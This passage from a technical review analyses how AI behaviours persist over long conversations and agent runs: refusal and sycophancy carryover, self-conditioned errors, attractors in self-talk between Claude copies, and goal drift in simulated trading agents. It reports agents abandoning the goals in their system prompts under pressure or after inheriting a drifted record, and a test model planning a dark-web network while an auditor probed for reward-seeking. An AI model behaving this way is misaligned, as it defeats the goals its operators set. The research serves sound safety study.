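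Simhi and colleagues also report that the models refused 73 percent of the SORRY-Bench questions, close to the 77 percent implied by the chain. On S-neg, both figures are 13 percent. If the reported and implied figures come from the same conversations, as they appear to, they almost have to agree, because the number of moves into refusal within a conversation can differ from the number of moves out of it by at most one.

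Suppose one conversation has ten refusals followed by ten compliant answers, and another has the same in reverse order. The counts give an entry rate and an exit rate of 1/19 each, which imply a long-run share of 50 percent. This matches the actual share, even though a model that always switches once, halfway through, does not behave like a memoryless chain. The four-point gap on SORRY-Bench can come from the ends of the conversations and from averaging the three models' tables. A better test would use early turns to predict later ones, as Geng and colleagues did with chains of rephrasings.

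### Similar questions or real carryover

A trace above 1 can arise because the model's earlier answers influence its later ones, which Simhi and colleagues call a carryover effect. It can also arise because neighbouring questions are similar, so a model that refuses one would have refused the next anyway.

Suppose that earlier answers have no influence on later ones, and that refusal depends only on the topic. The model refuses 95 percent of questions on the topics of three quarters of the conversations, and 22 percent on the topics of the rest. The counts would then give staying probabilities of 0.90 after a refusal and 0.66 after an answer, almost exactly the SORRY-Bench figures. But however long a conversation lasted, its refusal share would stay near 95 or 22 percent until the topic changed, rather than approach 77 percent.

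When the researchers shuffled the questions, the mean trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06, and the traces for the two refusal sets fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic. But shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions, so the result fits either explanation.

They came closer to separating the two in a test on Llama alone, where they cut the pool to 200 questions so that the same question came up after different answers. The published table for this test appears to have its row labels swapped, because its values match the main results only if the labels are exchanged. With the labels corrected, Llama refused a given SORRY-Bench question about 73 percent of the time after a refusal and 56 percent of the time after a compliant answer, a gap of 17 points. The gap was 5 points on Do-Not-Answer, 20 on S-pos, 13 on S-neg and 3 on each of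 the factual sets. The gaps are the same size with either labelling.

The main SORRY-Bench gap of 57 points is an average over three models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that refusal persisted mostly because the questions were similar. Sycophancy kept more of its persistence when the question stayed the same.

Carryover does exist, though. Under greedy decoding, a model should give different answers to the same question only if something earlier in the conversation differs. In the ordered conversations, Llama showed the behaviour on some occasions but not others for 9 to 33 percent of the questions that came up more than once, depending on the question set.

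An operator needs to know what causes the persistence. Persistence that comes from similar questions may disappear when the deployment's mix of requests changes, but persistence that comes from the model's own history will carry over from one task to the next unless something clears the history.

### Older turns and internal representations

The fitted chains predict each answer from only the one before it, but older answers matter too. Simhi and colleagues compared the chance of a behaviour after several consecutive turns that showed it with the chance when the oldest of those turns did not. The difference was largest for the most recent turn and dropped sharply for the turns two and three back, but it remained positive. The last label therefore omits some information that helps predict the next answer, and the influence of the start may last longer than the fitted chain implies. The sharp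 drop is also evidence that persistence is not caused only by topics that stay fixed for a whole conversation, although topics that change every few questions could produce the same drop.

The researchers then examined the open models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the representations at the start of answers that showed a behaviour, did the same for answers that did not, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 52 and 42 degrees for the refusal sets, 22 and 25 for the sycophancy sets, and 11 for both factual sets.

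Across the 18 pairs of model and question set, those with larger angles tended to have larger traces. The Spearman correlation was 0.78, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical. The researchers describe such models as geometrically trapped by their history. But the 18 points cluster by behaviour, so the correlation rests largely on a comparison of three behaviours. Shuffling the questions also reduced the traces towards 1 while leaving the angles almost unchanged, so a wide angle alone does not keep a model in a behaviour.

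### Why twenty turns could not reveal a very sticky state

The fitted exit rate from refusal on SORRY-Bench is 1,000 times that of the sticky agent in the previous section. If the fitted chain is right, the stationary share is a good forecast even for fairly short deployments. Over 1,000 turns, the average share of turns spent in refusal would be within 0.2 percentage points of the stationary share, whatever the first answer was.

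The conversations could still have missed a much stickier state. At the sticky agent's rates, about two of the 100 conversations in each pair would enter such a state, and together they would spend about 19 of the 2,000 turns there. The chance of seeing even one exit would be 0.2 percent. If the model refused everything there, those turns would raise the overall refusal share by at most one percentage point. A refusal that the model would soon abandon also gets the same label as one that it would repeat for 10,000 turns.

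The researchers also chose every question in advance, so the model's answers did not affect later questions. But an agent's answers change the files and web pages it sees next, so one bad answer can make another more likely even if the model's past behaviour does not directly influence it.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In the running-sum experiment from the previous section, models became less accurate as the share of errors in their history grew. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It appeared even in very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was entirely correct.

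A two-state chain that records only whether the last answer was right cannot represent this effect, because accuracy depends on the share of errors in the whole history. The state would have to include that share, and a few early mistakes could then influence a run for much longer than the two-state chain implies.

Sinha and colleagues noticed that the Qwen3 reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, which may explain why they escaped the effect. For models that don't reason, removing the history reduced the effect, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

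The task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same Qwen3 family on a counter that the model wrote down and increased by one at each step. The models kept the counter accurate where they had failed on the running sum, probably because the sum also required a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn.

Reasoning gives a model less protection when it retries a problem after seeing an earlier wrong attempt. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect draft solutions to a problem, told them to check the drafts, and asked for a new solution. Across eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, the drafts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from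 52 to 18 percent. GPT-5 fell only from 89 to 88 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99 percent.

The researchers chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, so the average loss on ordinary problems may be smaller. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, solutions written after seeing a wrong draft resembled its structure more closely than solutions written from scratch did. Accuracy fell on most tasks even when the prompt labeled the draft as wrong.

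Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own solution repeatedly, and its accuracy declined from round to round. Taking a majority vote over independent attempts raised accuracy, which suggests that the decline came from building on earlier attempts and not from a lack of ability. An agent that retries with its failed attempts still in context is in a similar position.

Agents show the same tendency when they choose actions. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* describes agents that imitate their own earlier responses instead of exploring actions better suited to the current situation. The paper proposes training the model to prefer responses produced from shorter histories, and periodically clearing old history while keeping recent information.

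### Recovery while the history remains

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain that runs over positions within a single answer. It assumes that refusal is an absorbing state, meaning that once the model has begun to refuse, it never goes on to write harmful content in that answer. Simhi and colleagues cite the paper for an account of how quickly unsafe behaviour gives way to safe behaviour, which is a broader question than the paper addresses.

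The theorem gives the number of fine-tuning steps needed to make refusal almost absorbing, meaning that a model that starts refusing almost never stops. In the paper's example, this takes 65 steps for a refusal state that the model stays in with probability 0.7. The update rule would push that probability above 1, so the paper rescales the table in its numerical experiments. A later version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports that training on examples with rotated text improved safety scores in six models. Neither version measures how a model recovers from one turn to the next.

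*Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) measured how long unsafe episodes lasted in safety tests of one 7-billion-parameter model. Fewer than half of the conversations that became unsafe recovered, and in those that did, unsafe episodes lasted about two turns on average. This average leaves out episodes that had not ended when the conversation did, so it makes the exit rate look too high.

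How long an influence lasts also depends on how it built up. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) found that the effect of a single assertion shrank by about 80 percent per turn, which would leave less than 1 percent after three turns. Preferences and facts about the user built up over many turns kept 58 and 78 percent of their effect, respectively, even after the researchers removed the original prompt and continued the conversation.

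Telling a model to disregard earlier turns often fails to undo their influence. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdraw the claim. The study tested seven open models on two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 pairs of model and question set. Shnaidman counted a pair as recovered if the model's accuracy and answer probabilities returned nearly to their levels without the pressure.

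A retraction by the user, a stronger instruction to reset, or a request to verify the answer restored only two or three of the 14 pairs. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored 11, and removing the pressure from the context restored all 14. That last result is close to guaranteed, because the model then sees almost the same text as in the comparison condition. Adding trusted evidence while keeping the history raised accuracy from 37 to 93 percent.

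Shnaidman tested the models immediately after the attempted repair, so the experiment does not measure an exit rate over later turns. The results still give operators a reason to check what a reset removes.

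## What models settle into when they read their own output

In the twenty-turn conversations, a model's answers could not change the later questions. In a feedback loop, each output becomes the next input. Running such a loop for many steps takes little compute, so researchers can observe the long-run distribution as it forms instead of calculating it from transition rates. They often find an attractor, a set of behaviours that the model reaches from many different starting points and then stays in.

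### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested language models with a design from research on human culture, in which each participant receives a story from the previous one and passes on a new version. Each call to a model contained only the text from the previous call and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers started from 20 human-written texts and ran five chains of 50 calls for every combination of text, instruction and model. With six models, this made 1,800 chains.

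They scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful, and positivity runs from −1 to 1. Difficulty is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters.

To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of a chain from its value in the initial text:

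final value = I + s × initial value.

Applying the line again predicts the value after another 50 calls. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeated application converges to I/(1 − s), which they call the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose the line for length has I = 300 and s = 0.4. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after 50 calls and 580 after 100, approaching 500. The strength is 0.6 because each block of 50 calls removes 60 percent of the remaining distance. The slope s plays the same role as the second eigenvalue of a two-state chain.

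By this definition, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest, with scores that quickly fell to nearly zero. Instructions that left more freedom produced stronger attractors. They were strongest for "continue", then "take inspiration", then "rephrase". Training the raw models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the attractor for toxicity and weaken the one for difficulty.

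When told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama-3-8B on the first call, but after nine calls Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. Someone who compared only the first answers could have chosen the wrong model for a long run.

The strength score measures how little a chain's final value depends on its initial text, not how much final values vary between chains. If chains ended anywhere between 100 and 5,000 characters regardless of where they began, the slope would be near zero and the strength would be 1. The estimated position can also mislead. For both Llama models, positivity clustered around two separate values, and a position fitted as an average could fall between them, where there are few texts. Perez and colleagues checked their method by comparing positions estimated from the first ten calls with the texts after 50, but they judged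 the match by eye.

### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models rephrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. The wording of each paraphrase came to resemble that of the one two rounds earlier. A sentence about the US Senate filibuster, for example, alternated between a version that began "In this way" and one that began "In this manner".

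Their score for this alternation is 1 minus the average edit distance between paraphrases two rounds apart, where identical texts have a distance of 0. It was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A chain that had stopped changing would score 1, as would one that alternated perfectly between two texts, so detecting alternation also requires comparing neighbouring rounds. With a more elaborate prompt that required varied grammar, paraphrases two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68.

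Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to the task. If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse also holds, so the previous text is always a valid answer to the current one. Four other reversible tasks, including translation back and forth, gave scores between 0.65 and 0.87. When the researchers required each paraphrase to differ from the last two texts, the chains cycled through three versions instead.

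The cycle persisted when the researchers chose at random among four prompts or alternated among four models. Replacing words with synonyms in 5 percent of the text after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. But the experiment's design favoured cycles, because the researchers generated ten candidates in every round and kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the pattern. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that most of their chains of sampled paraphrases were still producing new sentences after 450 rounds.

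### Detailed balance

An alternation between two texts and a one-way rotation through three differ in a property called detailed balance. A chain has this property if, once it has reached its stationary distribution, it moves from any state f to any other state g as often as it moves back:

π(f) × P(g|f) = π(g) × P(f|g).

Here π(f) is the stationary share of state f, and P(g|f) is the probability of moving from f to g in one step. The agent that got stuck with probability 1 percent and recovered with probability 4 percent satisfies the condition, since 0.8 × 0.01 equals 0.2 × 0.04. So does every other two-state chain with a unique stationary distribution. A rotation from A to B to C and back to A violates it, because the chain often moves from A to B but never directly from B to A.

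Detailed balance would make forecasting much easier, because the ratio of two states' long-run shares would equal the ratio of the transition probabilities between them. If an agent moved from a normal state to a bad one with probability 2 percent and back with probability 0.1 percent, the bad state's long-run share would be 20 times the normal state's, however many other states there were. An investigator could estimate this ratio from single steps, without waiting for any run to settle.

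Song and colleagues conjecture that agents driven by language models generally come close to detailed balance. In their simplest test, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26), such as "attitude", and had to produce another. In 20,000 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found five valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13, and GPT-5 Nano found 645, which was enough to test for detailed balance. For 140 groups of three words, the researchers multiplied the transition probabilities around the loop in each direction. Detailed balance requires the two products to be equal, and they were, within sampling error.

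They also fitted one number, a potential, to each state, so that the difference in potential between two states should match the logarithm of the ratio between the transition probabilities in each direction. The correlation between the potential differences and the log ratios was 0.77 for GPT-5 Nano and, over 50,228 recorded steps, 0.92 for an agent that searched for formulas to fit a dataset. It was only about 0.4 when the states were meaningless strings of digits. Simulated chains with exact detailed balance gave 0.90 for the word task and 0.97 for the formula agent, while randomised transitions gave 0.15 and 0.00. The two agents therefore came close to detailed balance but did not fully satisfy it.

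Part of this may have a simpler explanation. A model that ignored the current word and always drew from the same list of favourites would satisfy detailed balance exactly, because both sides of the equation would be the product of the two words' popularities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this, answering "attitude" in all of its roughly 3,500 recorded replies to "personal" and all of its 3,401 replies to "problem". The randomised comparison does not rule this out, because it redraws destinations uniformly rather than by popularity.

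The data also leave out much of what an operator needs. For the formula agent, the researchers saw moves in both directions between 1,373 pairs of states, and in only one direction between 18,935. Most of the one-way pairs were observed only once, so the return move may just be rare, but some of these moves could be irreversible. The correlation can't include pairs seen in only one direction. The researchers also dropped every step at which the formula stayed the same, so the data don't show how long the agent stays in a state. And they made the agent pick its starting formulas almost uniformly, whereas it would normally build on its best ones. They expect that detailed balance may fail when an agent interacts heavily with tools and its environment.

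### Two copies of Claude in open conversation

A model also reads its own output when it talks to a copy of itself. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a public report on its tests of the model, Anthropic described connecting two copies with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, and the copies often exchanged Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it emerged without intentional training.

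Claude Opus 4 also entered this state in automated behavioural tests that assigned it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. It did so within 50 turns in about 13 percent of these interactions. In one such case, an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous reward-seeking. The model began by planning a network on the dark web and ended by writing lines about a "gateless gate".

The 13 percent is the share of runs that had entered the state by turn 50, not the share of time spent there. If every run had the same chance of entering at each turn, that chance would be about 0.28 percent, and 94 percent of runs would have entered by turn 1,000. But if only certain tests led to the state, and did so early, the figure could stay near 13 percent however long the runs lasted. Anthropic gives no exit rate, so the long-run share of time spent in the state is unknown in either case.

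Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, compares several generations of models. The company ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, opened them with variants of "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and classified how they ended.

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss, with affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
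| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The topics also differed between models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 percent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of the Mythos Preview conversations centred on the model's uncertainty about its own experience.

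A share p measured from n independent conversations has a standard error equal to the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A share of 55 percent from 200 conversations has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 62 percent. The 9-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 has a margin of error of 9.5 points, so it could be due to chance. Anthropic also reports that the bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, but zero cases in 200 conversations would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 percent.

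These margins cover only chance variation under one set of prompts and one way of labelling the results. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled into spiritual bliss. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result conflicts with Anthropic's finding, and chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few conversations. The researchers used a different opening prompt and a broader definition of spiritual bliss, which counted any "spiritual/meditative convergence" or "symbolic compression". An exchange of single emoji may qualify under their definition but not under Anthropic's.

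### Why a share at turn 30 is not yet a long-run share

All these conversations begin nearly the same way, so the share in an end state at turn 30 may still depend on that start. Very different processes can produce a 55 percent share at that turn, as three invented examples show.

| Process | Turn 20 | Turn 30 | Turn 60 | Enter between turns 20 and 30, of 200 | Leave between turns 20 and 30, of 200 |
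|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters at 2.6% per turn, never leaves | 41% | 55% | 80% | 27 | 0 |
| Enters at 11% per turn, leaves at 9% | 54% | 55% | 55% | 45 | 44 |
| Every conversation settles before turn 20 for good | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns count conversations that were outside the state at turn 20 and inside it at turn 30, or the reverse. The first process is still far from its long-run share of 100 percent. The second has reached its stationary distribution. In the third, each conversation stays wherever it first settles, so 55 percent of runs end up in the state, and a different opening prompt could permanently change that share.

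Anthropic could tell these possibilities apart by labelling its 200 transcripts at turn 20 as well as at turn 30. If the share of conversations in circular talk about ending rose between those turns, the process had not settled by turn 20. If the share stayed level, counting the conversations that switched in each direction would show whether they were still moving between states or each stayed in one. Longer conversations would be needed to show whether circular talk is only a phase. It might become rarer after turn 30, because in a sample conversation from the Mythos Preview card, the copies tried several times to say goodbye, failed, and then began exchanging emoji, which is how most Opus 4.6 conversations ended.

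Lopez-Sola and colleagues come closest to such a test, because they had a model label the phase of each conversation throughout. Four models reached bliss within the first 30 of 60 messages and stayed there. If none of roughly 20 conversations left the state during the last 30 messages, the exit rate is below about 0.5 percent per message with 95 percent confidence. But each label covered a window of 14 messages, so the labels could have missed brief exits.

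### Partners with unequal influence

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied what happens when the partner is a different model. They report on seven models, though their methods list more. The models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side arguing for a position and the other against it. In self-play, both sides were copies of the same model, and in mixed play they were different models.

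The researchers converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and subtracted the average for the topic. Self-play debates began close together and then separated by model. Three repetitions of selected debates ended in similar regions, and the models also separated when neither side had an assigned position. This suggests that each model has its own attractor, though 20 turns are too few to establish how long a model would stay near it.

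Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The score cannot fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, but two models with identical distributions would score 2. All their models score between 1.5 and 4.1, and four of the eight listed score below 2.

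In mixed play, the partners usually moved towards each other. On average over 17 pairs, their endpoints were 23.6 percent closer together than in self-play. The distance shrank by 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly farther apart.

To compare influence, the researchers measured how far each model moved along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means the full distance. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, averaging 0.67, and Claude Haiku the least, averaging 0.27. Models also moved off this line by about 80 percent of the distance between the two endpoints, so a mixed debate is far from a simple blend of two self-play debates.

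Random variation probably inflates these values. The movement and the line to the partner both start from the same self-play endpoint, so a chance deviation in that endpoint makes a model look drawn to its partner even if the partner has no effect. A model whose debates vary more from run to run will also look more malleable.

The content of the debates is separate evidence that the models influence each other unequally. In self-play, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model did. This matches Anthropic's finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 made the conversation its main topic in half of its open-ended exchanges. Models paired with Claude Haiku began to make more of these comments too. Similarly, models paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 picked up flattery from them.

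An agent's long-run behaviour can therefore depend on which models it talks to, so testing it with copies of itself may wrongly predict how it will behave alongside different models, as in the populations of agents in a shared world described in a later section.

### Competing explanations of the attractors

One explanation is amplification. Ko and Geiping credit Scott Alexander with the idea that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, so a small bias compounds over many turns. The telephone game supports the general mechanism, since its chains often ended in text with properties that a single call did not produce. The gradual path from philosophy to gratitude to bliss also fits. But amplification does not predict which biases will grow, and in Ko and Geiping's debates without assigned positions, models settled at stable levels of support for a proposal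 instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

Another explanation, which Ko and Geiping take from a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, is that training underspecifies the assistant character a model is meant to play. Without a human to respond to, the model would then fall back on whatever its training reinforced most. This would explain why Claude models of different generations ended the same kind of conversation so differently. That difference is good evidence that training shapes the end state, but it would also appear if training only changed which small biases the copies amplify.

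*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) suggests self-reference as an explanation. Prompts that made a model attend to its own ongoing processing led several model families to describe subjective experience in similar terms, and the paper suggests that two copies of a model talking about themselves do much the same thing. Self-reference could explain the opening topics, including Mythos Preview's uncertainty about its experience. It explains the end states less well, because the paper found stronger effects in newer and larger models, whereas Anthropic saw the bliss state disappear from its newer models.

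The set-up may cause much of this behavior. Two copies with no task and no way to stop must keep producing text after they have run out of things to say. When Anthropic let the Claude Opus 4 copies end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before any spiritual exchange. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations because it comes from changing one feature of the experiment. Forced continuation also fits Mythos Preview's circular talk about being unable to finish. It does not explain why one model produces Sanskrit and another single emoji, so training must still contribute.

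Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the bliss attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue and not from a particular model, because models from several companies reached it from different starting points. But Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it under the same conditions, so the model matters. The paraphrase cycles are a better example of an attractor that comes from the task, since they continued even when four different models took turns.

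### From idle conversation to agents with tasks

Most deployed agents have a goal, and they read error messages, search results and files that they did not write. This outside information can push an agent out of a loop. The telephone game gives some support for this, because attractors were weaker under its more constrained instructions, but none of its tasks involved tools.

The evidence from Claude is mixed. Claude Opus 4 sometimes entered the bliss state even when it had a task, as the 13 percent figure shows. But those tests were conversations with an automated auditor, which are closer to the open-ended exchanges than a programming job is. Mythos Preview got caught in circular talk in more than half of its idle conversations, yet Anthropic's staff found that it stayed on task in long programming sessions, and early testers could leave it to work for many hours. These reports from staff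 and testers are impressions rather than measured occupancies, but they still make it unwise to treat the 55 percent as a forecast for a working agent.

A goal the model invents for itself seems to offer little protection. In Anthropic's experiments, some pairs began by setting themselves a small task or question but drifted away from it within a few turns.

Results from idle conversations apply most directly to the parts of a deployment that resemble them, such as when an agent has finished its work but its software keeps prompting it, or when two agents exchange messages while waiting for a result. If an agent completes its task at step 400 of a 1,000-step run and cannot stop, it spends the remaining 60 percent of the run without an external objective. How much time it spends in an idle attractor then depends mainly on when the software lets it stop, which an operator can change without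 retraining the model.

An idle stretch can also affect the work that follows it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues put finished conversations between two model copies into a model's context, then asked it for hazardous information. The share of safe responses rose for all five models that had room to improve, though only marginally for GPT-4.1 nano. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed, so the effect does not require spiritual content. Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

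## Trading agents that take over a drifted record

The feedback loops in the previous section drew models towards the same behaviour from many starting points. In experiments with simulated stock trading, however, a model's behaviour depends on where it starts. Given the same instructions, a model that starts from an empty record stays on task, but it often drifts from the task if it takes over from an agent that had already drifted.

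### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulation in which a language model manages money for a fictional fund, Apex Capital. Each step is one quarter. The model receives a budget, news articles and growth forecasts, can look up each company's carbon emissions, and then buys and sells shares. Its system prompt sets one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. The model cannot do both, because the polluting companies grow much faster. In one example quarter, they are forecast to grow 8 to 11 percent, while the clean companies are forecast to grow less than 2 percent.

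The pressure to abandon the goal comes from news articles and emails. A pension fund might write that it cannot pay its retirees unless returns improve. Once the agent starts to drift, the simulation shows it articles that praise the new direction. No message orders the agent to change its goal.

Arike and colleagues measured drift through actions by comparing each run with a baseline without pressure. If the agent in the baseline puts 80 percent of its available money into stocks that fit its goal, and under pressure puts in 60 percent, its drift score is 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, which means failing to sell the old stocks after the goal changes. They ran every condition with 20 random seeds.

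The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

Drift returned when the agent had to change its behaviour partway through. Its instructions were to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then to minimise emissions. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, including those with a first phase of 64 steps, but it sometimes failed to sell a few old stocks.

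To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly all cases, so length alone does not explain it. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of earlier actions in their context, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

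Models also continued each other's runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made wrong purchases for the first time when it continued a record written by GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Again, most of the differences were not significant.

This last test uses a seeded start, in which the experimenter places an agent directly in a chosen state instead of waiting for it to get there. This saves a lot of testing when the state is sticky. The sticky agent described earlier left its bad state an average of 0.19 times per 10,000 episodes of 20 steps. If all those episodes began in the bad state, about 20 would contain an exit.

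### The same models from two starting points

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) applied seeded starts to newer models. They tested eight configurations, which were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. They generally ran the trading experiments with ten seeds.

They also changed the drift score. The action score of Arike and colleagues adds up investments over the whole run, so an early wrong purchase counts until the end. The new score depends only on how the agent's money is invested at the current step:

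drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total budget.

The drift score is 0 if all the money fits the goal and 1 if the agent has invested everything and none of it fits. An agent that sells all its wrong stocks and buys the right ones returns to 0 at once.

From a clean start, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero drift, apart from minor fluctuations, through 30 steps of pressure to give up profit for the environment. The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let each newer model continue it for ten steps.

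Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning adopted the drift and generally increased it. In one run, Qwen3-235B described a renewable energy stock as central to "our commitment to sustainability", despite an instruction in its system prompt to ignore emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

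In the goal-switching tests, the agent had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps, then work out for itself when to start maximising profit. When the newer models ran the whole simulation themselves, they usually recognised the switch, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted noticeably after the 32-step phase. In the takeover version, GPT-4o-mini ran the emissions phase and ten more steps, then a newer model took over for another ten.

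Finally, in the goal-reversal test, each model continued from its own record. The model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions and the model continued for ten more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually noticed that its earlier actions conflicted with the new goal. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Without reasoning, it consistently kept pursuing profit.

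| Model | Recovers from a pressured record | Recovers after a 16-step first phase | Recovers after a 32-step first phase | Adopts a reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | No | Usually |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
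| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

The first three columns show whether a model consistently recovered within ten steps of taking over from GPT-4o-mini. A model marked "no" may therefore have recovered partly or fully in some runs. GPT-5.1 was the only model that passed every test.

A simple test of whether models follow the system prompt over the user did not predict these results. In that test, the system prompt set profit as the goal, and a user message immediately changed it to low emissions. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the worst at recovering from a drifted record. Both Gemini configurations usually followed the user in the test but handled the goal reversal well.

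The results may be poorer after the longer first phase partly because the agent takes over more of the wrong stocks. Menon and colleagues found that models that identified the new goal usually spent each new budget correctly but kept the old environmental stocks. Suppose quarterly budgets are equal and prices stay constant. An agent that takes over 26 quarters' worth of wrong stocks and only redirects new money still has a drift score of 72 percent after ten steps. If it takes over 42 quarters' worth, as it could after the 32-step phase, the score is 81 percent. The agent makes the same mistake in both cases, so the higher score does not show that a longer record influences it more.

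### Slow recovery or no recovery

Suppose an agent is either on task or drifted at each step. We can then estimate the rate of entering drift from runs that start clean, and the rate of leaving it from runs that start drifted. If ten clean-start runs of 30 steps contain no entries, the entry rate is below about 1 percent per step with 95 percent confidence. If ten drifted-start runs of ten steps contain no exits, the exit rate is below about 3 percent per step with the same confidence.

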